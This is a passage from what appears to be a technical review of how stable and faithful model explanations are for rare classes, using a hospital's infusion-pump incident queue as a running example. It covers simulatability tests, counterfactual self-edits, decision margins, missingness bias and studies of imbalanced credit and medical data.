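Simulatability can also compare rationales with token attributions, once the tester has put the attributions into words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage, and gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of a model's answer to one question. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the other. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

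| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Word or phrase with the highest attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A single word hardly helped, probably because it lacked context. A reader who sees only "breathing" cannot tell whether the patient stopped or kept breathing. Rewording the attributions into more fluent sentences removed most of the plain template's benefit.

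Chain of thought's lead is partly due to the test's design. Two questions about the same passage can overlap, so step-by-step reasoning about one may contain the answer to the other. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of its benefit was not specific to Llama. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user led to better predictions than their reasoning traces. The traces were about five times as long, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

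Longer outputs are harder to predict than labels. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but had much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

### Finding informative edits automatically

These tests need edits that reveal something about the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. An agent then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A judge scores how well these experiments support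 the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers because of the function's parameter names. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. Then they tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activations helped Claude Opus 4.8 tell true claims from false ones.

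None of the tools helped. With Gemma 3 27B as the target, every setting tested changed the ROC-AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. One tool describes activations in words. Its descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit had an effect. This result concerns explanations drawn from a model's internals, so it does not contradict the gains from rationales.

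The team also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, which improved their predictions even on new kinds of prompts. However, a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so this experiment gave no evidence of the self-knowledge that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported.

An investigation cost about $1.90 in Claude fees, so investigating 50 mislabelled serious-injury reports would cost about $95, plus the cost of running the hospital's own model. But CHIVE screens out behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, because random variation makes small rates hard to measure. If the model called an overdose a "malfunction" in one run out of ten, the pipeline would skip it. Karvonen and colleagues also removed edits whose effects disappeared when an agent reworded them. Their results therefore describe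 behaviour with a clear cause and underrepresent the unstable cases that a stability test looks for.

### Asking the model to change its own answer

In the reverse test, the tester asks the model to edit the report in a way that would change the model's answer, then runs the model on the edited version. This test has no predictor. The edit is **valid** if the answer changes and **minimal** if no smaller edit would have changed the answer.

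A useful edit has to be both valid and small. In the pump report, the model might propose deleting "breathing", but the leave-one-out table shows that "serious injury" would still have a probability of 0.52. This edit is therefore invalid, and it wrongly implies that the prediction requires that word. Rewriting the report to describe a flat battery would probably be valid, but such a large change reveals almost nothing about why the model predicted "serious injury".

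It is hard to prove that an edit to free text is minimal, because the tester can't try every possible alternative. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this by describing simple tabular cases in words. Each of their three datasets had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible combinations, so they could run each model on all of them and find the nearest case with a different answer. They then measured how far the model's edit overshot:

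$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the original case, $x'$ is the model's edit and $x^*$ is the nearest case that changes the answer. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full span of the dataset.

When the seven models could edit freely, their edits nearly always changed their answers, but the edits were large. OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to edit a house to be worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

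When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the share of exactly minimal edits rose from 2.9% to only 14.9%.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several simple causes of the failed edits. Rewording the request made little difference. When they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so a shifting decision boundary was not the main cause. o3 could always pick the closest of four cases, so it understood the distance measure. The models seemed to fail because they did not predict their own answers. The researchers found no attempt at such predictions in 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, and telling the model to make them raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

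Newer results on ordinary text look better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. But the study could not measure how far the edits were from the smallest ones that would have worked, so swapping five words in a long review would count as a small change even if swapping one would have been enough.

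The same study found that asking the model to identify the key evidence first made its edits smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important. But those edits changed the answer less often, so the prompt had made the explanations more plausible and less faithful.

### A medical version

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried the reverse test on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. Six models each had to change a case as little as possible, while keeping it realistic, so that a specified different answer became correct. In one successful example, MedGemma 27B raised a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which raised the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

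Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. These are the reasons the others failed:

| Failure | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The answer did not change as required | 385 | 57% |
| The edit changed too much | 175 | 26% |
| The edit restated the new answer instead of changing the facts | 104 | 15% |
| The output was unreadable | 8 | 1% |

The 25% rate is not directly comparable with the validity rates from Mayne and colleagues, because here an edit also had to be plausible and limited in scope. Counting the 175 oversized edits as valid would raise the rate to 45%. But in both studies, when a small edit was requested, the most common problem was that it did not change the answer.

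Accuracy was a poor predictor of success. MedGemma answered 87% of the original questions correctly and succeeded on 63% of its edits, while a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters scored 82% and 10%. The ranking is tentative because no clinician checked the edits. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of them, even though it was one of the six models tested. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers could have changed by chance.

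### Why both tests can mislead for a rare class

If the model gives 98% of edited reports a label other than "serious injury", a predictor who always guesses "not serious injury" will be right 98% of the time. That leaves almost no room for improvement, and the overall gain mostly reflects the common labels. Suppose a predictor guesses whether the model will label each of 1,000 edited reports "serious injury":

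| | Model says "serious injury" (20) | Model gives another label (980) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanation | 8 | 900 | 908 |
| Correct with explanation | 4 | 940 | 944 |
| NSG | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The overall NSG of 0.39 would be higher than that of any model in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, yet the explanations halved the number of correct guesses for serious injuries. Reporting the gain separately for each label shows this drop.

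Cases should be grouped by the model's answers, because the predictor has to guess those answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* balanced the correct labels in its sets of similar cases, but this does not guarantee that the model's answers are balanced. Qwen3-0.6B gave the same answer to almost every case in a dataset, so a predictor could do well by learning to guess that answer.

Even with the labels separated, a predictor can score well by always guessing "no change" if few edits change the answer. If the model keeps "serious injury" for 80% of the edited overdose and burn reports, that predictor scores 80%. The tester can run the model on many edits first, then choose equal numbers that did and did not change the answer, so that always guessing "no change" scores 50%. CHIVE's test set is similarly balanced, with equal numbers of true and false claims. A balanced set shows whether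 explanations help tell the two outcomes apart, but not how often staff would guess correctly in the real queue.

Small samples also make NSG unstable. If the predictor is right on 16 of 20 serious-injury pairs without explanations, one more correct guess with them raises NSG by 0.25, so the tester should report the counts alongside the score.

The reverse test has a similar problem because changing a label can be much easier in one direction. To move a report out of "serious injury", the model can delete everything about the patient. To move a malfunction report into that class, it has to add harm that is serious enough but not fatal. If the tester asks for both kinds of edit across the whole queue, 98% of the attempts will be on malfunction reports, and the tester will learn little from the average about the model's explanations of real injuries. The tester should report validity and edit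 size separately for each direction, and name the target label in the request. Otherwise, an edit that changes the injury to a death would count as a valid explanation of why the report was not a malfunction.

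## Why rare-class cases are fragile

A rare class is hard to test because it has few cases, and a model's answers and explanations for it may also be less stable than for other classes. Researchers have measured such effects in imbalanced credit, weather and health data, mostly with tabular models. Several mechanisms could cause the same problem in the device queue, but the evidence for them in language models is uneven. One of them can make a rationale look more stable while making it less accurate.

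### Small margins

The **margin** of a case is its distance from the point where the model's answer would change. A rare-class case can have a small margin even when it contains strong evidence for the class, because a model trained on few such cases assigns the class a low baseline probability.

Suppose a simple classifier, trained on the device queue, labels each report either "serious injury" or "other". It adds up the evidence in log-odds:

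$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \sum_i w_i$$

Here $P$ is the probability of "serious injury", $b$ is the base rate and $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th cue in the report. At a base rate of 2%, the sum starts at about −3.89. At 50%, it starts at 0. Suppose the report contains two cues, "stopped breathing" with a weight of 2.5 and "naloxone" with a weight of 2.0:

| Cues in the report | Probability at a 2% base rate | Probability at a 50% base rate |
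|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| "Stopped breathing" only | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| "Naloxone" only | 0.13 | 0.88 |

Removing either cue flips the label at the 2% base rate but not at 50%, even though the cues have the same weights in both cases. A paraphrase that only weakens the cues could also flip the label at the 2% base rate. If it weakened each cue by 0.35, the probability would fall from 0.65 to 0.48 at that base rate, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 at 50%.

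The same starting point makes the common class's labels harder to change. A report with neither cue starts 3.89 on the "other" side, so even adding "stopped breathing" would not change its label.

In this example, the label is fragile but the attributions are stable, and the explanation changes only when the label flips. Removing a cue always lowers the log-odds by the cue's full weight, so the scores are 2.5 and 2.0 at both base rates. Measured in probability, leave-one-out scores are larger for the rare class, at 0.52 and 0.45 against 0.11 and 0.06.

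In more complex classifiers, a small margin can affect the attributions directly. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) found that the nearest point on the decision boundary had the most influence on a LIME explanation. For most cases, that point's explanation was also more uncertain than the case's own. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same prediction. Their explanations can have different top features where the boundary between the classes is jagged. Neither paper concerns language models.

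A prompted language model may not encode the base rate this way. It has not been trained on the hospital's queue, so it has no access to the 2% figure unless the prompt includes it. It might initially give the four labels about equal probability, or favour "serious injury" because the report mentions a hospital patient. The log-odds example therefore describes a classifier fine-tuned on the queue better than it describes a general-purpose model working from instructions.

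### Language models near the boundary

The link between small margins and changed answers holds for language models. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. One question was to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B gave the right answer, 300, with a few accents missing, but a different answer after one more edit, even though the numbers and answer options stayed the same.

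The margin is the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most likely answers. For each model, the questions it had originally answered correctly were sorted into four equal groups by margin. If margins made no difference, each group would contain about 25% of the answers that went from right to wrong. The group with the smallest margins contained 63% to 97% of them, depending on the model and the amount of editing.

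There is a mathematical reason for this pattern. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) proves that an edit can flip a label only if

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\hat{y}}| + \max_{j \ne \hat{y}} |\Delta_j|$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap between the scores of the top two labels before the edit, and $\Delta_j$ is the change in the score of label $j$. These are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The paper is about image classifiers, but the proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so it applies equally to labels from a language model. In the pump report, "serious injury" has a probability of 0.91 and "malfunction" 0.06, which puts their scores 2.72 apart. An edit that moves every score by less than 1.36 cannot change the label. In the two-cue example at the 2% base rate, the gap is only 0.61, so an edit that moves each score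 by 0.31 can be enough.

Some edits push many cases in the same direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions for models that read both text and images. The new margin $m_c$ was approximately a linear function of the old one:

$$m_c \approx a m_0 + b$$

A positive margin means "yes" and a negative one means "no", so the answer now changes at $m_0 = -b/a$ instead of at 0. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is −0.9, and the question is whether a report describes a serious injury. Every "yes" with an original margin below 1 becomes a "no", while every "no" stays as it was. A neutral wrapper that pushes answers away from the rare class could therefore flip the answers for many serious-injury reports without changing any others.

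Uncertainty also predicts flips under paraphrase. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical model answered questions about images, and rewording the questions changed 114 of its 861 answers. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over several answers. About 82% of the time, an answer that flipped had higher entropy than one that did not. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of the answers cut the flip rate among the rest from 12.1% to 5.7%. A hospital could use the same screen, but if serious-injury reports have smaller margins, they will make up a disproportionate share of the reports it sets aside.

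These studies show that low-margin answers are fragile, but they do not compare rare classes with common ones. A tester can check whether rare classes have smaller margins by comparing serious-injury reports with malfunction reports. If the margins are similar, small margins cannot explain a difference in stability between the two classes.

### The rarest of three labels

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) provides more direct evidence about a rare class. Three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, labelled 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Experts had already labelled 645 of the papers "new finding", 109 "technical advance" and 62 "interesting hypothesis".

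Li changed the prompt in ways borrowed from survey design. Some versions reordered the answer options, and another asked which options were *not* the main contribution. Across all the papers, these changes flipped 10.5% to 25.4% of the smallest model's labels. For each model, "interesting hypothesis" had the highest flip rate under most changes.

The margin between labels can be very small. For one of these papers, about health-care priorities in Oregon, Li asked the smallest model about each label separately and scaled the three probabilities to add up to 1. The correct label, "interesting hypothesis", got 0.326, and the other two got 0.337 each. With a gap this small, almost any edit to the prompt could change the answer.

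Rarity probably did not cause the difference between classes. The prompt contained no examples or class proportions, so the models had no direct way to learn that hypotheses made up 8% of this collection. "Interesting hypothesis" is also vaguer than "technical advance", as Li acknowledges, and a vague category could be unstable at any base rate. In addition, Li changed the question and answer options rather than the abstracts, and measured labels without explanations.

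The study also found that, for hypothesis papers, labels that flipped were often more accurate than those that stayed the same. This may be because a model that calls nearly everything a "new finding" will do so whatever the order of the options. In the device queue, a model that calls every report a "malfunction" would be just as stable and would miss every serious injury.

### Masked words and default classes

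Many attribution methods remove words, and the damaged text can systematically push a model's predictions towards a particular class. This is called **missingness bias**. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which an image classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

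The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on clean and masked inputs:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs. The result is 0 if masking leaves the shares unchanged. It does not show which class gained, and it can hide a large change in a rare class. Suppose a model labels 1,000 reports before and after a tester masks some of their words:

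| | Clean reports | Masked, rare class shrinks | Masked, rare class grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious injury" | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Other labels | 980 | 995 | 960 |
| Missingness bias | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The measure is the same in both cases, even though the model loses three-quarters of its serious-injury labels in one and doubles them in the other. If the class had started with 500 reports and lost three-quarters of them, the measure would be 0.32, about 40 times as high. A tester should therefore look at the counts for each class as well as the overall figure.

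The default class may not be the most common one. A scan with most of its area blacked out shows few signs of disease, so "healthy" is a natural default regardless of how many healthy scans were in the training data. In the device queue, a report with most of its words missing might look like "no device problem", even if "malfunction" is much more common. A cautious language model could instead treat an unreadable report as serious.

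This shift would distort attributions differently for each class. Suppose that deleting any word from the pump report makes the text look slightly more like "no device problem" and lowers the probability of "serious injury" by 0.05. Even "the" would then get a score of 0.05, as if it were evidence of an injury. In a report labelled "no device problem", deleting "the" would raise the probability of the label, so the word would get a negative score. If every deletion shifted the probability by the same amount, the ranking of the words would not change, but deletions that damage the sentence more could cause a larger shift.

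Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so it should be less affected than LIME or SHAP. The bias can also affect stability tests that edit inputs by deleting words.

The bias does occur in a language model. Sridhar and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the words in medical exam questions with a placeholder and gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B. Even after fine-tuning the model on masked text, they measured a bias of 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on the other, though correcting the model's output scores can reduce it. The classes in this test were the answer options of multiple-choice questions, so a drift towards option B, for example, would not be evidence of a drift towards "healthy". It is still an inference that a language model would drift away from a rare class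 in particular.

### Too few examples to settle on a cue

Training on a handful of cases may leave a model with several ways to recognise the class, some of them accidental. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, give a simple calculation. Take a feature that has nothing to do with the class and is present in half of all cases. The probability that it has the same value in all $n$ cases of the rare class is

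$$2^{1-n}$$

If an irrelevant feature has two equally likely values, the probability that it matches across all serious-injury reports by chance is 100% with one report, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. But a report has many irrelevant features, such as its length, its tense, the time of day and the hospital that sent it. With 1,000 such independent features, about two would match across all ten reports by chance.

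Examples from the other classes can expose such a coincidence. If all ten serious-injury reports come from the larger of two hospitals, but so do half of the other 490, the hospital is not enough to identify an injury. These examples help less when the feature is rare in the other classes. Suppose eight of the ten serious-injury reports use a form with the heading "Event narrative", and almost no other report does. Adding thousands more malfunction reports would not show the classifier that the heading is irrelevant.

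Hackstein and Bender also tested the effect on tissue images from different hospitals. They arranged the data so that one hospital supplied 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common class. With equal numbers in both classes, the classifier relied partly on colour differences between the hospitals' images. They then kept the rare class at 100 images and added common-class images, which improved accuracy averaged over the combinations of class and hospital. Accuracy fell when the common class was 30 times as large as the rare class, because the class imbalance then interfered with training.

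Even genuine cues can leave training undecided. In reports of morphine overdoses, "stopped breathing" and "naloxone" often appear together, so one trained model might rely mainly on the first and another, equally accurate, mainly on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits what any ranking of features can achieve:

1. Two equally good models rank the same pair of features in opposite orders.
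2. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models.
3. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other.
4. Whichever feature comes first, the ranking contradicts one of the models, so it is not faithful to both.

In this proof, "stable" means that an explanation stays the same when the model is retrained, not when the input is reworded. An explanation can avoid the contradiction either by describing each model separately, and so changing when the model changes, or by averaging over many models and reporting a tie.

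Caraker and colleagues also tested how class imbalance affects the problem. They generated data with ten features in two groups of five, where features in the same group were strongly correlated. They then trained 30 models at each level of imbalance and compared the order of the 20 pairs of features within the groups:

| Ratio of the two classes | Pairs with an unstable order | Highest disagreement between models |
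|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 | 48.0% |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 | 51.7% |
| 1:5 | 20 of 20 | 51.7% |
| 1:10 | 20 of 20 | 51.7% |
| 1:20 | 20 of 20 | 51.7% |

The last column gives the share of model pairs that disagreed about the least stable pair of features. With 30 models, this share peaks at 51.7%, when the models split evenly. In balanced data, the models were already split almost evenly on at least one feature pair, and imbalance spread the problem to the rest. Caraker and colleagues' explanation is that a small class constrains training less, so more models fit the data about equally well.

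The experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in the device queue, where the ratio is 1:49. Its features were artificial and strongly correlated by design, and the count peaked at 1:5. The rankings also describe each feature's importance across a whole dataset, while a token attribution explains one report.

For text, the same paper offers only preliminary evidence. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked words by attention score. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring words, and "not" and "bad" changed places in 40% of the models. The experiment did not vary class imbalance, and the researchers note that their proof does not cover attention scores.

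None of these experiments edited inputs, but they suggest how a classifier could fail a stability test. If a classifier relies on the heading "Event narrative", a paraphrase that drops the heading but keeps every medical fact could change both the label and the top word, which would reveal a real fault in the classifier. Replacing "naloxone" with "an antidote to morphine" could have a similar effect on a classifier that relies on "naloxone", but it would not affect one that relies on "stopped breathing". Two equally accurate classifiers could therefore get different stability scores on the same ten reports.

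A general-purpose language model is better protected in one respect, because it has learned from other texts that it is dangerous to stop breathing. But if a prompt contains two examples of serious injury and both involve infusion pumps, the model could treat "pump" as a sign of injury. This is an inference from how the other kinds of model behave.

### Rationales that describe the typical case

A rationale can also replace the unusual facts of a case with more typical ones. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found this in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, when they asked five language models to explain decisions to the people affected. The decisions came from random forests trained on tabular data about loans, jobs and education. For each unfavourable decision, the language model received the person's details, the three features with the largest SHAP scores, and the averages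 or distributions of each feature among people who were accepted.

In the employment data, the random forest predicted which employees would leave, and the explanation had to say why those employees were denied a promotion as a result. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's actual value with the most common value among accepted employees, then based a reason on it. It wrote that employees who had received job offers from other companies "have had limited external offers", and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included protected attributes such as age and gender, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt left them out.

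Van den Bulck and colleagues interpret this as the model inventing a reason when nothing in the prompt seems to justify the decision. They found other errors of the same kind. In a third of the student cases, all three main features counted in the student's favour, but two Mistral models presented some of these features as risks. For example, they described students who had never failed a class as having faced challenges in the past. GPT-4o mini also reversed the effect of having one to five years of work experience in 37 of 39 cases, because it associated longer experience with employees being more likely to stay.

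Larger models stated the values much more accurately. In the employment data, with the protected attributes included, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 stated at least 99.9% of the values correctly, compared with 94.6% for GPT-4o mini.

The result is direct evidence about language models, but the task differed from the one in the device queue. The models were explaining a random forest's decision instead of their own, and the typical value was in the prompt, so they could have copied it. That value was also typical of accepted employees, not necessarily of a common class. The study therefore shows that a model can replace a real value with a typical one, but not that this happens more often in rare classes.

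A model could plausibly give a rare-class case the right label but the wrong rationale, because a rare class has few examples to show how much its cases vary. Suppose an infusion pump's battery overheats and burns a patient badly. The label "serious injury" is correct, but most serious injuries from infusion pumps in the model's training text may be overdoses. The rationale might then be that the pump gave too much medication. A reviewer who saw only the label and the rationale would have no reason to suspect an error.

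A stability test might give this error a high score, because the rationale could describe the same overdose after every paraphrase of the burn report. The tester could catch the error by replacing the burn with an electric shock, which keeps the label but changes the injury, and checking whether the rationale still describes an overdose.

### When the rare class is the more stable one

Explanations for a class can also be unstable because nothing in the text marks that class. Loncour and colleagues found this when they replaced the name "James" with random words. An attribution can score only the words that are present, so when the evidence for a class is that "John" is missing, no word can be credited. In their experiment, the scores were spread more evenly over the sentence, with slightly higher averages at the beginning, at the end and around the replaced word.

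Their result concerns retraining, so it does not directly show what happens when someone rewords a sentence. They also did not vary how rare the classes were. They did find that stability differed between real French news reports and opinion articles, which suggests that the effect of class is not limited to artificial sentences.

In the device queue, this could make the rare class the more stable one. Serious-injury reports often contain distinctive evidence such as "stopped breathing", "burn" or "naloxone". A malfunction report may have no such marker, so deleting any single word may hardly change the probability, and noise may determine the order of the scores. To test whether the model relies on the absence of harm, the tester has to add evidence of harm, such as "The patient stopped breathing", and see whether the label changes.

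The more fragile class can also differ between versions of the same model. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared two saved versions of a model that labelled texts as positive or negative. One was more robust on negative texts and the other on positive texts. A hospital that updates its classifier should therefore test every class again, even if "serious injury" was the more stable class in the previous version.

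The hardest case is a rare class that is also defined by the absence of something. Suppose the hospital adds a label for near misses, where a pump gives an overdose but the patient comes to no harm. The overdose points towards "serious injury", and the only evidence against that label is that the report mentions no harm. Such a report could have a small margin, few similar training examples and no distinctive word for an attribution to pick out.

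## What studies of imbalanced data have found

The direct evidence on class imbalance and explanation stability comes mostly from studies of tabular data about loans, patients, employees and weather, where SHAP or a similar method scores columns instead of words. Several of these studies also retrain the model instead of editing the input, so they don't test the effect of rewording a report. Their results give reason to suspect that explanations for serious-injury reports are fragile, but they don't measure how fragile those explanations are.

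### Credit scoring

Far fewer borrowers default than repay, so lenders have long worked with imbalanced data. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) made defaults progressively rarer in records of UK home mortgages from 2016 to 2020. They used random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as the imbalance grew, and they found similar results on two public credit datasets.

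In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) added logistic regression and neural networks. They also tested cost-sensitive versions of all four kinds of model. These versions most often learn to minimise the bank's expected losses instead of prediction errors. In their calculations, a missed default costs the bank 75% of the loan, so missing one on a £100,000 loan counts ten times as much as missing one on a £10,000 loan.

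They used four public datasets with default rates from 6.7% to 30%, and followed the same procedure for each:

1. Set aside 300 borrowers for testing.
2. Resample the other borrowers so that defaults make up a chosen share, from 1% to 30%, of a training set of fixed size.
3. Train the model and compute SHAP and LIME scores for the 300 test borrowers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 25 models for each default rate, then measure how much each borrower's explanation varies between them.

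One of their measures, the coefficient of variation, divides the standard deviation of a feature's importance by its mean and averages the result over all features. A feature with a mean importance of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient of 0.25. The other measure, sequential rank agreement, is the variance of a feature's rank, averaged over the features that reach the top ten in any of the models. Despite the name, a higher value means less agreement. A feature that ranks second, third and fourth in three models has a variance of 1.

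The coefficient of variation generally rose as defaults became rarer, most sharply at default rates of 1% and 3%. The cost-sensitive models had a higher coefficient at every default rate and were more affected by imbalance. The rankings followed the same pattern, with some exceptions. On two datasets, for example, the SHAP rankings did not become steadily less stable as imbalance increased.

The ordinary XGBoost model cut expected costs by 29% compared with assigning every applicant the average default rate, and the cost-sensitive one cut them by 55%. Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that the cost-sensitive models' explanations are less stable because these models learn from costs as well as outcomes, so a few very expensive defaults can have a large influence. A hospital that trained its classifier to weight each missed injury by its severity might have the same problem.

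The procedure makes it hard to tell why rarity matters, because the number of defaults falls along with their share. In the home-equity dataset, a training set would contain about 1,130 defaults at the 30% rate but 38 at the 1% rate. Every training set includes all the available defaults at 30%, but at 1% each has a new sample of 38, and two training sets share about one default. Some of the extra variation must therefore come from training the models on different borrowers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the scores in the largest dataset also became less stable when defaults rose to 25% or more.

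The results also provide little evidence about explanations for defaulters, because the test sets kept each dataset's original default rate. In the largest dataset, only about 20 of the 300 test borrowers had defaulted. The study mainly shows that a model trained on few defaults gives unstable explanations for borrowers in general.

### Lung cancer in primary care records

Rai, He and colleagues compared the two classes in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (2025), using UK primary care records of about 1.4 million people, of whom 8,412 (0.6%) had lung cancer. They trained a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network on sets of 13,460 patients. Half the patients in the reference set had cancer, and the other sets had progressively fewer cases, down to 82 at the original rate of 0.6%.

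For each of 100 test patients, the researchers compared the ten most important features in the reference model with those in a model trained on imbalanced data. Besides Jaccard overlap, they measured what they call rank agreement, which is the number of features in exactly the same position on both lists divided by the number of features that appear on either list. At the original cancer rate, rank agreement with the reference was below 10% for all three kinds of model, with both LIME and SHAP.

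For one patient with lung cancer, LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 in the XGBoost model trained on balanced data and 0.01 in the model trained at the original cancer rate. The SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, and smoking dropped from second place to third. The second model also gave the patient a lower probability of cancer. This partly explains the smaller scores, because SHAP values add up to the difference between that probability and the model's average output, but it does not explain the change in order.

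Two explanations can share most of their features even when their rank agreement is below 10%. If one new feature enters at the top of a ten-feature list and pushes the others down a place, nine of the original ten features remain but rank agreement is zero. However, two random rankings of the study's 27 features would score about 2%, so the explanations had kept little of their exact order.

The study also lacks a noise floor. Two models trained on different balanced samples would disagree to some extent, but Rai and colleagues do not report how much. They found that every imbalanced model differed significantly from its reference, but almost any retrained model would differ from the reference, because the reference agrees perfectly with itself.

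They then compared 100 patients with cancer and 100 without. In both groups, agreement with the reference fell as imbalance grew, and the difference between the groups was not significant. This is evidence against the idea that imbalance harms only the rare class's explanations. But it is weak evidence that imbalance affects both classes equally, because rank agreement was already so close to zero at the original cancer rate that the groups had little room to differ.

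Accuracy was not a reliable sign of the change. The random forest ranked patients by risk about equally well at every level of imbalance, but at the original rate the order of its explanations had almost nothing in common with the reference order.

### Noise in the input, with and without synthetic cases

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra kept each model fixed and edited the input, as a paraphrase test does. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) introduces the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). For each case, they made 20 copies with small random changes to the numbers, typically about 3%, to imitate rounding and reporting errors. They then compared the SHAP scores of the copies with the original scores:

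$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\overline{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j - \phi'_j|}}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j|}\right)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the original score of feature $j$, $\phi'_j$ is its score in a copy, and the bar is an average over the copies. The weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's original rank, so a change in the top feature counts twice as much as the same change in the second. The formula gives 1 when nothing changed. For the six words in the earlier comparison of the pump report with its paraphrase, it gives 0.72, while the cosine similarity is 0.95.

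Researchers tested four tree-based models on data about customers leaving a phone company (26.5% left), bad credit risks (30%) and employees resigning (16.1%). They trained each model once on the original data and once after applying SMOTE, a method that balances the classes by creating synthetic rare cases from real ones.

On the first two datasets, SMOTE changed the average CIES by between −0.06 and +0.02. On the resignation data, every model's explanations became less stable, even though its predictions improved:

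| Model | CIES, original data | CIES, with SMOTE | F1, original data | F1, with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.936 | 0.772 | 0.172 | 0.333 |
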